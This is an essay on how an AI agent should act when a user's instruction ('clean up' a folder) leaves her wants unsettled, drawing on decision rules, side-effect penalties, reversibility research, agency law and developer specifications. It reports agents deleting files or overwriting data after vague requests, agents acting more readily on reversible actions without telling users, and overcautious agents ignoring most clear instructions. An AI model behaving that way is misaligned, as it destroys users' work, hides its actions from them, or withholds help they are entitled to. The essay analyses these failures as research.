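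## Acting conservatively while the want is unsettled

If Mara is on a plane and the handover is the next morning, the agent has to deal with the drafts without her. The case for acting conservatively is that when no fact favours one option, the agent should choose something she can live with, or undo, whichever way she later decides. Archiving the drafts would satisfy her either way, and she could take them out again. The agent has to know what she might come to want and how bad each mistake would be for her, but it doesn't have to discover what she wants.

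Acting conservatively is easy when one option satisfies her on every admissible completion of what she wants. If none does, the agent needs a rule for choosing, and decision theorists have several that don't require probabilities.

### Three rules on Mara's table

*Maximin* selects the option whose worst result is best. *Minimax regret* selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, where an option's regret in a row is how much less value it has than the best option in that row. A *liberal rule* permits any option that is best on at least one completion.

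| Option | Worst value | Regret if tidiness wins | Regret if the record wins | Best on some completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the drafts | −100 | 0 | 109 | Yes |
| Archive the drafts | 7 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Leave the drafts | 0 | 10 | 0 | Yes |

Under maximin the agent archives the drafts, because archiving has the highest worst-case value, 7. It also archives them under minimax regret, because the largest possible regret is 2 for archiving, 10 for leaving them and 109 for deleting them. If it could only delete or leave the drafts, it would leave them under both rules. Theories of vagueness provided no guidance in that case.

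Maximin and minimax regret can recommend different actions. Suppose Mara would be 20 points unhappier in the record row whatever the agent did, because caring about the record would make her notice how poor her notes were. Archiving would then be worth −13 in that row and leaving −11, so a maximin agent would leave the drafts. The regrets would be the same as before, so a minimax-regret agent would choose as before. This is a reason to prefer minimax regret here, since the agent can't influence the 20-point loss.

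Minimax regret still requires comparing the sizes of losses across rows. If tidiness mattered less than a fifth as much as it does in the table, leaving the drafts would have the smaller maximum regret. The liberal rule needs only a ranking within each row, so it doesn't require comparing a tidy-minded Mara's satisfaction with a record-minded Mara's.

Bales and colleagues call maximin absurdly extreme. They add that the worst possible outcome is often the same for every action, so the rule permits them all. For example, the office could burn down whatever the agent does with the drafts. The objection has less force when the rows are only the ways Mara might decide. But it applies again if we admit far-fetched completions, because a single one on which she hated archives could change which action the rule picks.

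### A rule that forbids compromise

The liberal rule permits deleting the drafts or leaving them, but forbids archiving them, the only option that would satisfy Mara however she settles what she wants. The rule can give this result in other cases too. Hare defends a version of it for people with incomplete preferences, and the philosopher Robert Williams develops one in *Decision making under indeterminacy* for cases where there is no fact of the matter.

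Williams imagines a machine that leaves it indeterminate whether Alpha, who goes in, is the same person as Omega, who comes out. Alpha cares only about himself. Making an investment that pays off for Omega is worth 100 to Alpha if he is Omega and −100 if he is not. Refusing is worth 10 or −90 in the same two cases. If Alpha had an even chance of surviving, he should invest, since investing averages 0 and refusing averages −40. But there is no fact about whether he survives, and in Williams's model he may do either and should choose at random.

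The paper ends with a patient on the borderline between life and death. Expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive, and no treatment is best if the patient is dead. A doctor who didn't know which was true might sensibly hedge with a cheap, mediocre treatment. But if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, Williams's model forbids the cheap treatment because it isn't best either way. Archiving is Mara's equivalent of the cheap treatment. Williams also argues in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* that choices between conflicting values should be treated as choices under indeterminacy, so Mara's case seems to fall under the model.

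Whether the model forbids archiving depends on which completions we count. Mara could decide that tidiness and the record matter equally. With equal weight on the two rows, archiving is worth 7.5, leaving is worth 4.5 and deleting is worth −45, so archiving is best on that completion and the liberal rule permits it. Isaac Levi, whose account of indeterminate belief Williams adapts, includes all such mixtures. Williams thinks adding them would be ad hoc when the uncertainty comes from indeterminacy. That seems right for the patient, because no definition of "alive" makes the patient half alive, but Mara can care about both tidiness and the record.

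Archiving also looks different if we treat it as a way of postponing the decision. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined that Alpha could earn a few dollars by putting off his choice for five minutes. This is clearly a good deal, but the original model forbade it because Alpha knows he will choose at random later. On either view of who he is, waiting therefore looks worse than immediately doing what is best on that view. Williams found this result unacceptable and revised the model so that Alpha can in effect compare plans such as "wait, then invest".

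On the revised model, the agent may archive the drafts so that Mara can delete or restore them later, but only if waiting loses no value. Suppose dealing with the archive reduces the value to her by 1. Deleting the drafts now is worth 10, compared with 9 for archiving and then deleting them, and leaving them in place now is worth 9, compared with 8 for archiving and then restoring them. Acting now is better in both cases, so the agent again may not archive them.

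The bigger problem for a developer is that the liberal rule permits deletion however we treat archiving. Williams suggests that a permissible act can still be reckless, and that a further rule could specify what it takes to avoid recklessness. Levi's further rule is roughly to pick the permitted option with the best worst case. If the permitted options are deleting the drafts and leaving them, the agent would leave them.

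Bales and colleagues defend a different principle, *Competitiveness*, on which an action is permissible if its consequences are no worse than those of any alternative, however the world turns out. Archiving is permissible because Mara doesn't prefer deleting or leaving to it. Deleting is also permissible, so the principle gives Mara no protection, even though an agent that followed it would not be irrational.

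In Hill's *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (2016), a choice with higher stakes requires more confidence in the beliefs behind it. A person's preferences are indeterminate when her confidence is too low for the stakes, and one way to choose is to rely only on the beliefs she holds confidently enough. An agent could apply this to its predictions about Mara. If it is 90 per cent sure that she would choose tidiness, that is enough to move the drafts but not to delete them.

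### Treating the instruction as evidence

AI researchers had worked on cautious machines before language-model agents existed. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start with an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function, a formula that scores a robot's behaviour. She expects the robot to meet grass and dirt, so she rewards reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. Then the robot meets lava. Her formula gives lava an arbitrary score, and a robot that simply maximised the formula might drive into it. Their method has four steps:

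1. The robot treats Alice's formula as evidence about what she wants and not as a definition of it.
2. It assumes that she was likely to choose a formula that leads to good behaviour, by her true standards, in the environment she had in mind. The probability of her choosing a formula rises exponentially with the true value of the behaviour it would produce there.
3. It works backwards with Bayes' rule to get a probability for each possible true reward. The formula can't distinguish between rewards that differ only over lava, because Alice's environment had none.
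4. It plans cautiously, avoiding places where the remaining candidates disagree.

In a simulated grid, robots using this method avoided lava even when Alice had built no lava detector. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to carry out the last step, including maximising the worst-case reward, either for each state or for a whole path, and comparing each state with a baseline.

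Mara's "clean up" is like Alice's formula. She was probably picturing stray downloads when she said it, so her instruction is better evidence of what she wants done with downloads than with drafts. The third step requires a true reward to recover, but there is no true value that Mara puts on deleting the drafts. The fourth step doesn't need one, because the agent can avoid actions on which her admissible completions disagree badly even though none of them is the true one.

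Agents that take such instructions literally can do damage. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), computer-use agents given vague requests to "clean up" a spreadsheet dropped rows or overwrote values, destroying the original data. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) describes a test in which a user running low on storage wanted only a list of old files to consider for cleanup, but the agent deleted files.

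### Limiting side effects

Another approach limits an agent's effects on the world without trying to work out what its user wants. Early proposals penalised large or irreversible changes, and a later one, *relative reachability*, penalised actions that made other states harder to reach. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), bases its penalty on how well the agent could still pursue a set of other goals.

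The designer supplies these auxiliary goals. For each one, the agent compares how well it could achieve the goal after acting with how well it could achieve it after doing nothing. The sum of the differences is the penalty. The agent divides the penalty by a scale, such as the total it could achieve after doing nothing, and multiplies it by λ, a number that sets how cautious the agent is. It then subtracts the result from its task reward.

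Suppose one auxiliary goal is being able to produce any draft on request, and the other is being able to produce a tidy folder on request. The task reward is based on a face-value reading of "clean up". After doing nothing, the agent could achieve each auxiliary goal to degree 10, so the scale is 20.

| Option | Task reward | Could produce any draft | Could produce a tidy folder | Penalty | Final score |
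|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the drafts | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 − 0.5λ |
| Archive the drafts | 8 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 8 − 0.05λ |
| Leave the drafts | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The agent deletes the drafts if λ is below about 4.4, archives them if λ is between 4.4 and 160, and does nothing if λ is higher. AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, which helps avoid giving the agent a reason to manipulate or protect particular capabilities.

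*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner's thesis, reports that AUP scales to complex environments. But Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, note that AUP gives no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often things will go wrong. Their method replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, raising λ after a bad outcome and lowering it after a good one. This requires someone to recognise a bad outcome, which Mara may not be able to do until she has decided about the drafts.

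AUP suits a user who hasn't settled what she wants, because the agent never needs to know what she wants done with the drafts. But in our example, we included the drafts in the list of goals because we knew they might matter to her. If keeping the folder tidy had been the only goal on the list, deleting the drafts would have carried no penalty. Turner's idea is that an action with large effects on many different goals probably has a large effect on the one that matters, which is a reason to make the list long and varied.

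### Reading wants from the state of the folder

People's surroundings already contain some evidence about what they want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) points out that when a robot arrives, people have already been shaping the place to suit themselves. Its algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, infers a reward by considering what people could have done to bring about the present state, given what they wanted. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is untrodden, people have presumably been avoiding it, and the robot should too.

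Mara's drafts have survived for up to two years, which may mean that she wanted to keep them or that she never got round to deleting them. The carpet is informative because people were content with it, whereas Mara has just asked someone to change her folder.

Her past behaviour is a better guide to her file names. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) has agents use demonstrations of earlier behaviour to work out how to carry out an underspecified request, such as "Prepare an apple". The agent picks the preference that the demonstrations make most probable, so it will pick one even if the user has no preference on the point.

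### What it takes to undo something

Much of the recent work on language-model agents focuses on whether an action can be reversed. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own context, which it can always roll back, from its changes to the world, which it may be unable to undo. *POLAR* (2026) scores how reversible each action is. An early irreversible action can also limit later corrections, as *Designing for Doubt* points out, so its harm includes its later effects.

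Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist. The person or agent relying on the undo must be able to write it back without help. No outside party may have seen the changed state or acted on it. Archiving Mara's drafts may meet all three conditions on the evening before the handover and fail two the next day. If the handover ends her write access, she will need her colleague's help to restore the drafts. Her colleague may also have started work based on the tidier folder. So archiving is reversible only for a while, and the agent should tell Mara how long she has.

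Restoring the drafts can also cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file that someone else had since changed. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the other person's work. Merging the versions preserved that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone to sort out. These were small tests on made-up files, but Mara would face the same problem if she restored a copy of the whole folder after her colleague had added notes.

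Knowing that an action is reversible can also make agents less careful. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents whose tools showed them only part of the relevant information. In one condition, 4 of 13 agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. In another, 12 agents acted, and 11 of them told the user in at most half of those runs, so Mara may not know there is anything to undo.

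### Doing nothing can also do harm

Critics of caution point out that inaction is a choice too. Leaving the drafts is worth 0 to Mara if she settles on tidiness, and her colleague will have to work around them. Both cautious rules already take this into account, which is why the agent archives the drafts under either one.

The objection is harder to answer when the effects of inaction can't be undone. Suppose one of the drafts contains participants' names and addresses, and the colleague will be able to see the whole folder tomorrow. Leaving the draft there would disclose those details, and no backup could reverse that. The agent should move the draft somewhere private before the handover, even though Mara hasn't decided about the drafts, because she could reverse the move more easily than the disclosure, whatever she decides. A rule of "when in doubt, don't touch anything" would expose the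 details, so acting conservatively sometimes requires the agent to intervene.

### Safe compared with what

The *baseline objection* is that we can't call an action safe without comparing it with something, and the right comparison depends on what the user wants. AUP compares each action with doing nothing. Suppose the server will purge the drafts unless someone moves them now. The agent will be able to produce them later only if it moves them. Moving them therefore changes what it could achieve by 10 and incurs a penalty, while doing nothing incurs none.

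The baseline could instead be what a careful colleague would do, but then someone has to decide what a careful colleague would do with these drafts. Overman and Bayati leave the choice of baseline to the designer, who can pick the action that does least harm on some known measure, the action whose scores vary least between overseers, or doing nothing. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* gives a reason to favour doing nothing, which is that people have already arranged things to suit themselves, so acting is more likely to spoil them. That is a good reason to leave a stranger's living room alone, but it is weak when the owner has asked for the room to be cleaned.

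Reversibility doesn't avoid the problem either, because undoing an action often leaves some trace. Waghmare and Sufi have a class for actions that, once undone, leave a limited difference the person accepts. Mara might not care that the restored drafts have new modification dates, or the original dates might be the part of the record she needs.

The objection is right that caution depends on what the user cares about, as Armstrong argued about low impact. But the agent needs only Mara's settled wants to act cautiously. She may know that she would hate to lose the dates without knowing whether she wants the drafts. Minimax regret also needs no baseline, since it compares each option with the best one available in the same row. The objection applies again where she has no settled want about the traces an undo would leave. Someone else then has to choose the baseline, as developers do when they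 publish general rules about caution for their models.

### When caution adds up

An assistant can make a reasonable cautious choice on each question and still do a poor job overall. Suppose it faces 60 minor questions about the folder, such as whether to merge two similar notes. On each, a bold choice has a regret of 0 or 3, depending on how Mara would decide, and a cautious one has a regret of 2 either way. Minimax regret favours caution every time, for a total regret of 120. If her decisions are independent and equally likely to go either way, bold choices would give a total of about 90. Caution would also leave her with a folder full of duplicates and "to review" subfolders after she asked for a clean one.

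The agent can avoid much of this by applying the rule to the whole job, because all 60 bold choices are very unlikely to turn out badly. That reasoning doesn't extend to deleting the drafts, where a single mistake means a loss of 109. The reasoning also relies on predictions about how Mara would decide, and on her decisions being independent. If all 60 depended on whether she cares about the record, the bold choices could all go wrong together, for a total regret of 180.

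Being cautious by stopping for approval has the same problem. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs that contained no attacks, and their reversibility-based gate would have stopped for approval 1,904 times. A simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data would have stopped 1,895 times. So in that test, classifying actions by reversibility did not reduce interruptions.

When Mara is indifferent, caution only wastes effort. Any reasonable order of subfolders suits her equally, so all the regrets are zero and the agent gains nothing by saving a copy of the old order or writing a note about the change. The rules don't require caution in such cases, and the waste comes from agents that are cautious in the wrong places. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Mistral Large 3 acted on only 8 per cent of clear instructions, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23 per cent and Kimi K2.5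 on 44 per cent. When their tools hid relevant information, the same agents went ahead at their usual rate.

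## Filling the gap by convention

An experienced colleague who took on Mara's folder wouldn't treat each of the sixty small questions as a separate risk, because she has seen handovers before and knows roughly what people expect to find afterwards: no duplicates, one final version of each document, and a note saying where things are. Mara relied on this kind of knowledge when she gave such a short instruction. Most people do when they delegate, because spelling everything out can take as long as doing the job.

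This suggests that when a user hasn't settled what she wants, an agent could instead do what a request like hers normally calls for. The agent then needs facts about what people in Mara's position generally expect, and those can exist even if there is no fact about what she wants done with her drafts. The relevant conventions are about how to do a job. The meaning of "clean up" doesn't help, since the phrase ordinarily covers both archiving the drafts and deleting them.

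### What an agent may reasonably assume

Courts have long had to decide what someone may do when given an incomplete instruction. In agency law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under her control. Section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law, covers the agent's authority and is reprinted with worked examples in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025). The agent may do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Both depend on what the agent reasonably understands when deciding how to act. A mechanic told to repair some brakes can pick up a half-inch socket without asking, but can't open a laboratory to develop better brakes.

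If the agent knows what the principal means by her words, that meaning counts, however eccentric. Otherwise the agent has to read them as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and the agent's duty to act in the principal's interest. In one example, Paul hires Adam to buy him some first-edition gaming books. Adam has authority to sign a purchase agreement for them. But if the seller, an enemy of Paul's from school, has slipped in a clause that sends any claim over the bullying Paul suffered there to arbitration, Adam has no authority to sign, because no reasonable person would think a request to buy books covered that clause.

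If Mara's agent were a person, the test would give fairly clear results. A person who saw that all her other folders put the date first would name the files that way, and would keep the raw data after noticing that it was another team's only copy. Moving old drafts into a subfolder is an ordinary part of cleaning up. Deleting two years of them isn't necessary for a tidy folder and would be hard to reconcile with a duty to look after Mara's interests. So the agent may archive the drafts but probably may not delete them.

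The test gives this answer even though Mara hasn't decided, because it depends on what the agent could reasonably conclude from what it knew. Her later decision doesn't change the answer. If she realises next week that she would have been happy to lose the drafts, an agent that deleted them still overstepped.

The test mostly sets limits, so the agent can't use it to decide whether to sort the archive by month or by experiment. It also doesn't apply directly to software, because a machine or computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, as Kleinberger (2011) explains in a textbook on agency law. AI developers can still use the law as a model.

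### Rules for what nobody mentioned

Contract law fills gaps with default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise. If a shop orders fifty chairs and nobody mentions the price, a US court can supply a reasonable one. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that default rules can serve two purposes. A *majoritarian default* is the term most parties would have chosen, so they don't have to write it down. A *penalty default* is a term that at least one party would not want, which gives that party a reason to say what it wants. Their example of a penalty default is the rule for a contract that omits the number of chairs. A court will refuse to enforce it, in effect setting the number at zero. Neither party wants that, but they can state the number much more easily than a court can work it out.

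We can try a majoritarian default on Mara's drafts. Suppose that 100 people gave her instruction about folders like hers and that, after thinking it over, 80 would put tidiness first and 20 the record. With the same invented values as before, the options compare like this:

| Option | People who would like it most | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the drafts | 80 | −12 |
| Archive the drafts | 0 | 7.8 |
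| Leave the drafts | 20 | 1.8 |

"What most people would choose" is ambiguous. If everyone had already made up their minds, most would choose deletion. If they had to agree on a rule before knowing which group they would end up in, they would do much better to choose archiving. Mara hasn't decided, so she is in the second position. Ayres and Gertner also doubted that a default should always follow the majority, because a default that suits the minority can be better if the majority can opt out more easily. Here the 80 could type "delete the old drafts" in a few seconds, but the 20 couldn't get their drafts back if the default were deletion.

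Under one possible penalty default, the agent would never touch a draft its user hasn't mentioned. People who want tidy folders would soon learn to mention their drafts. Users would learn this faster if the agent deleted unmentioned drafts, but those who didn't know the rule would lose work first.

Penalty defaults are designed for people who know something and haven't said it. Mara knows how she wants her files named, so a rule that left all the names alone might well prompt her to say. She hasn't decided what to do with the drafts, so a penalty default could only push her to decide, and only if she knew about it when she gave the instruction. In a later article, Ayres and Gertner argued that the way to fill a gap in a contract should depend on why the gap is there. That seems right for Mara too. If she left a gap because she couldn't decide, the default should be one that people would accept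 before deciding, and the best candidate for the drafts is archiving.

### Norms that come with a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that an AI system serving one person in a particular role should be aligned with the standards appropriate to that role, rather than with the person's preferences. For a general-purpose assistant, these standards come from "the *normative ideal* of a good assistant". The paper rejects preferences as the target because they change, other people influence them, and they are often incomplete. A system that treats incomplete preferences as complete may reliably push people towards particular outcomes, such as a certain career, before they have formed any preference between the options.

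Developers may already be doing something like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's responses and the developer trains the model to produce responses that would get high ratings. Researchers usually describe this as aligning the model with human preferences. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that the raters mostly judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than say what they would want for themselves. On this view, their ratings are evidence about a standard.

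The ideal assistant accepts that some choices are hard and doesn't pretend to know which option is better. It helps the person make an informed choice and stays neutral about the result. With Mara, that could mean archiving the drafts for now and giving her a list of the ones that contain steps missing from the final version, without recommending what to do with them. A default rule about drafts could also lead the agent to archive them, but it wouldn't cover how to treat someone who is undecided. The role norm does, and it also applies to decisions that no default covers. Its weakness is that it is vague, so an agent trying to "respect her autonomy" still has to work out what the folder should look like tomorrow morning.

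### What developers have published

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) includes almost exactly Mara's case. In its list of risks, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI puts this under "misaligned goals" even when the cause is a misunderstanding, whereas Christiano would say that an aligned assistant had made a mistake. OpenAI's remedy is for the assistant to consider "which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and ask questions where appropriate. The assistant should also take extra care with actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

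In a March 2026 post explaining the document, OpenAI wrote that it expects models working as agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. An agent that stopped whenever a detail was missing would therefore also fall short of this expectation.

Much of the *Model Spec* consists of defaults, and these differ in how easily someone can override them. Overriding a user-level default takes an explicit instruction, but context can be enough to override a guideline. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has overridden the guideline against swearing without mentioning it. If "keep the user's drafts" were a guideline, the agent might take Mara's remark that the old drafts could probably go as enough to override it. If it were a user-level default, the agent would keep the drafts until she clearly told it to delete them. A rule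 that protects things people can't get back should probably be a user-level default.

OpenAI writes defaults even though a model could in theory work some of them out from general principles. It considers this impractical for a model to do on the fly, and thinks doing so would make the model's behaviour less predictable. Predictability especially helps someone like Mara. If she knows what the agent does with drafts when she doesn't mention them, she can leave the question alone until she is ready to think about it.

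Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, whose publication Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026, combines a few hard constraints with heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values. Anthropic may also give Claude supplementary guidelines on specific matters such as tool integrations, and it wants Claude to put these ahead of more general forms of helpfulness because they often reflect knowledge or context that Claude lacks by default. The constitution applies agency law's word "principals" to Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users, whereas Paul's agent had only Paul's objectives to consider. When Mara says nothing about her drafts, a guideline from Anthropic or an instruction from an operator may already cover them.

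Mara can't yet rely on such documents the way she could on a contract term that a court would enforce. OpenAI states that its production models do not fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

### When there is no convention, or more than one

Conventions can conflict just as wants do. Researchers are supposed to keep a record of how they reached their results, and people who hand over a folder are supposed to clear out what the next person doesn't need. Mara may be undecided because she accepts both conventions. If so, an agent that looks up what people normally do will only find the same conflict.

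Small differences in context can also change what is normal. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) reports on a case about roofers who ordered, opened and installed shingles for some homeowners. The court held that terms printed on the package bound the homeowners. But according to Open Casebook, another court held that a tax and estate-planning attorney had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement in his client's hospital admission form. Opening the package was part of the roofers' job, whereas agreeing to arbitrate was not part of the attorney's. An AI agent would have to be good at telling such cases apart.

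One reply is that conflicting conventions can still agree on what to rule out. Neither tidying nor record-keeping requires anyone to destroy the only copy of a draft without asking. Another is to have a rule for conflicts, such as OpenAI's rule that a model should default to inaction when two of its highest-level principles conflict. But inaction isn't always safe, as when leaving a draft alone would expose participants' addresses to Mara's colleague.

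New kinds of task may have no convention at all. A human assistant would need days to read three hundred drafts, so Mara would have time to notice what was happening. An AI agent could read them all in a few minutes, merge them into one annotated history of the project and delete the originals. Nobody has settled expectations about that. The legal test can still be applied, because it depends on what a reasonable person would infer and doesn't require an established custom. However, that person is supposed to be in the agent's position, and no person has been in this one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that imitating human judgement may be enough for most everyday situations, but that questions far from past human experience may need AI systems that can reason explicitly about norms. Such reasoning would bring back the unpredictability that OpenAI's defaults are meant to reduce.

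### Who the defaults suit, and who writes them

A default that suits most people can be wrong for Mara. Legal scholars made the same complaint about contract law, and Scott (1990), in *A Relational Theory of Default Rules for Commercial Contracts*, describes a series of arguments for replacing general defaults with more complex and specific ones. An AI agent could tailor its defaults much further than a court can. It could have one rule for researchers' drafts, another for drafts by researchers in Mara's field, and another for drafts by researchers who have kept every draft since 2024.

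The extra detail helps as long as it reflects something that affects what people want. But the more closely a rule fits Mara, the more it depends on facts specific to her. A rule that fitted her perfectly would have the agent do whatever she would choose, and there may be no fact about what she would choose for the drafts. At some point the agent has to stop tailoring the rule and treat her as one of a group of similar people.

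Whoever writes the defaults also influences a great many decisions. OpenAI describes its systems as interacting with hundreds of millions of people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, accepts that it is too early to make Anthropic's constitution hard to amend, but complains that the document doesn't address who is in charge of amending it. An article in Lawfare notes that system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model before a conversation begins, can change rapidly, and that labs other than Anthropic keep theirs private. A default in a private prompt could serve the company without users noticing. For example, a firm that sold storage by the gigabyte would profit if its agent always archived files instead of deleting them.

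The companies have partial answers. Publishing the rules lets people object to them. OpenAI commits to optimising responses for the user's benefit rather than for revenue. In February 2025 OpenAI also described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules, though it did not yet consider their views broadly representative.

The most common answer is that users can override a default they dislike. This protects people who know what they want, but it does much less for the undecided, who have nothing to replace the default with and so are the most likely to end up with it. This hardly matters for old drafts, but it would matter if an assistant always steered undecided students towards the same few careers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* holds that society will have to decide collectively what makes a good assistant. That seems better than leaving it to a few companies,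 but nobody has yet built the institutions to do it.

### Whether it is still her intent

The objection most relevant to intent alignment is that relying on convention changes the goal. An agent that does what people normally expect is conforming to a social norm, but an intent-aligned agent, by Christiano's definition, is trying to do what Mara wants.

Following convention is often also doing what the person wants. If Mara expects the agent to handle whatever she didn't mention in the usual way, then the usual way is what she wants, even if she couldn't say what it is, much as someone who orders "the usual" at a café wants whatever that is. This probably covers a good deal of her request, including the removal of duplicates. It is less plausible that it covers the drafts. She might be glad to have the agent follow custom there too, or she might feel that what happens to two years of her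 work isn't a matter of custom.

If she has no such want, a defender of convention can at least put her wants first. The Restatement does this by considering what a reasonable person would assume only when the agent doesn't know what the principal means. An agent that worked the same way would follow Mara's wants on the settled part of the task, as far as it knew them, and use conventions for the rest. Some conventions would still be unacceptable. If her office's custom were to delete old drafts, following it would not determinately satisfy her, because on one admissible completion the loss is a disaster.

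*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* would accept that the target has changed and see this as an improvement. It holds that an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, but that learning how to assist someone with those preferences is a separate matter. The norms themselves then need judging, since the paper argues that many social norms are oppressive and shape people's preferences against their own interests. If a user had always deferred to others at work, an assistant that followed workplace custom might defer on her behalf, though she had never chosen this.

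Christiano defines intent alignment by an agent's motives, so whether an agent that follows a convention is intent-aligned may depend on why it follows it. One agent might archive the drafts because that is the rule, and would have deleted them if the rule had been to delete. Another might archive them because custom is its best evidence of what Mara could live with, and would drop the custom as soon as it learned that she hated archives. Both would do the same thing in the folder, but only the second is clearly trying to do what she wants.

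## Treating the target as something made in the interaction

An agent that consults custom to learn what Mara could accept is still looking for an answer that existed before it acted. Many researchers in human-computer interaction, and some in AI alignment, think that no such answer exists on points like the drafts. On their view, Mara's request was an early step in her thinking, and a good agent would help her with the rest.

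Suppose the agent shows Mara three of the drafts before deleting any. One contains a calibration step that the final version leaves out. She had forgotten this step, and she now tells the agent to keep any draft that explains something missing from the final version and delete the others. The agent could not have found that instruction in her earlier messages, because she had not yet thought of it. Her new goal is a *co-constructed target*, meaning one that came to exist through the exchange.

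### Users who are not oracles

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, trace part of the idea that the target is made in the interaction to the philosopher John Dewey, who argued that people form provisional goals while acting and adjust them as they see the results. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (2023) treats alignment as a joint activity in which a person and a support agent talk until they share a representation of the person's needs. This leaves open whether the person had those needs before the conversation.

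*Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, a position paper by Nathanael Jo and three colleagues at MIT, is more direct. The title refers to the 1940 film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water, falls asleep, and wakes to a flooded room. In a "Fantasia interaction", the system commits to one concrete reading of a prompt that may be only an early sign of what the user will want. Jo and colleagues blame both users and developers. Users write quick prompts because working out what they need is tiring, and because extra prompts feel free once they have paid for a subscription. Developers train models to produce a finished answer in one go.

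They describe three ways in which this goes wrong:

- *Premature execution* is carrying out a request before the user has worked out what she wants. If the agent deletes the drafts as soon as Mara asks for a clean folder, she has to discover her view of them by repairing the damage.
- *False satisfaction* is a result that pleases the user now and undermines her longer-term goals. Mara might admire the tidy folder on Friday and find in March that she can't explain one of her results.
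- *Anchoring* is the pull of an early suggestion on everything the user considers afterwards. If the agent proposes an archive sorted by month, Mara may spend ten minutes adjusting the months without asking whether she wants an archive.

Jo and colleagues mainly criticise machine-learning research for assuming that users know exactly what they want. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a standard model of a human and a machine working together, the human knows her own reward function and the machine has to learn it. Research on personalisation likewise assumes that each user has a stable hidden profile. Jo and colleagues tried CollabLLM and STaR-GATE, two methods that train models to hold better conversations, on realistic requests. From this qualitative check, which was not a controlled experiment, they concluded that such methods mostly ask what the user meant. They propose that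 a system choose among four moves: suggesting other kinds of help, asking for missing information, helping the user form her intent, and going ahead.

The criticism fits the research on clarifying questions, which mostly used simulated users with complete goals. But several of the paper's own examples involve something that was true of the user all along. A person who asks for productivity tips turns out to be burnt out, and a student who wants a problem set solved needs to understand the material. "False satisfaction" also makes sense only if there is a fact about the user's longer-term goals. Anchoring doesn't depend on such a fact, and Jo and colleagues suggest a way to measure it without knowing what the user wanted. Their measure is *path dependence*, or how closely the final result resembles the system's first suggestion.

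### A model in which wants can move

Kanwal and Tran offer a formal version of the view. They start from three claims about preferences: they come in layers (momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values), they change over time, and people construct them by interacting with the world. So they put the person's preferences inside the model, where the system's behaviour can alter them. At each step t there is a state of the world x, a state of the person's preferences θ and a state of her beliefs b. The system takes an action a within an interaction structure m, which covers how it presents information, frames options and asks questions. Together these determine the probabilities for the next step:

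P(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁ | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

In Mara's case, archiving the drafts is an action. The agent's choice to open with "Delete 300 old files?" or with a sample of three drafts is part of the interaction structure, and it can change θ before the agent touches a file.

The system's goal is the person's well-being over the whole course of events, subject to five conditions on how it may change her.

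| Condition | What it requires | For Mara's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers of her preferences stays below a limit | It doesn't exploit her hurry to make her act against her commitment to documenting her work |
| Reflective endorsement | Her dissatisfaction, looking back from the end, stays below a limit | She doesn't wish it had taken another course that was readily available |
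| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to where a baseline would have taken them | It doesn't talk her out of caring about the record |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind her preferences don't grow on average | It doesn't leave her believing that the final version contains every step |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure it is of her preferences, the more it protects her options | It archives the drafts while she is undecided |

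This is a sketch, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge. They leave open how to measure the distances, where to set the limits and which baseline to use, and they haven't tested the model on a system. The system in their model tries to improve the person's "true experienced well-being", which nobody constructs and the system can only estimate. That moves the fixed target from what Mara wants done with her drafts to how well things go for her. A sceptic can then ask whether there is always a fact about which outcome leaves her better off.

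### Tests of how the agent got there

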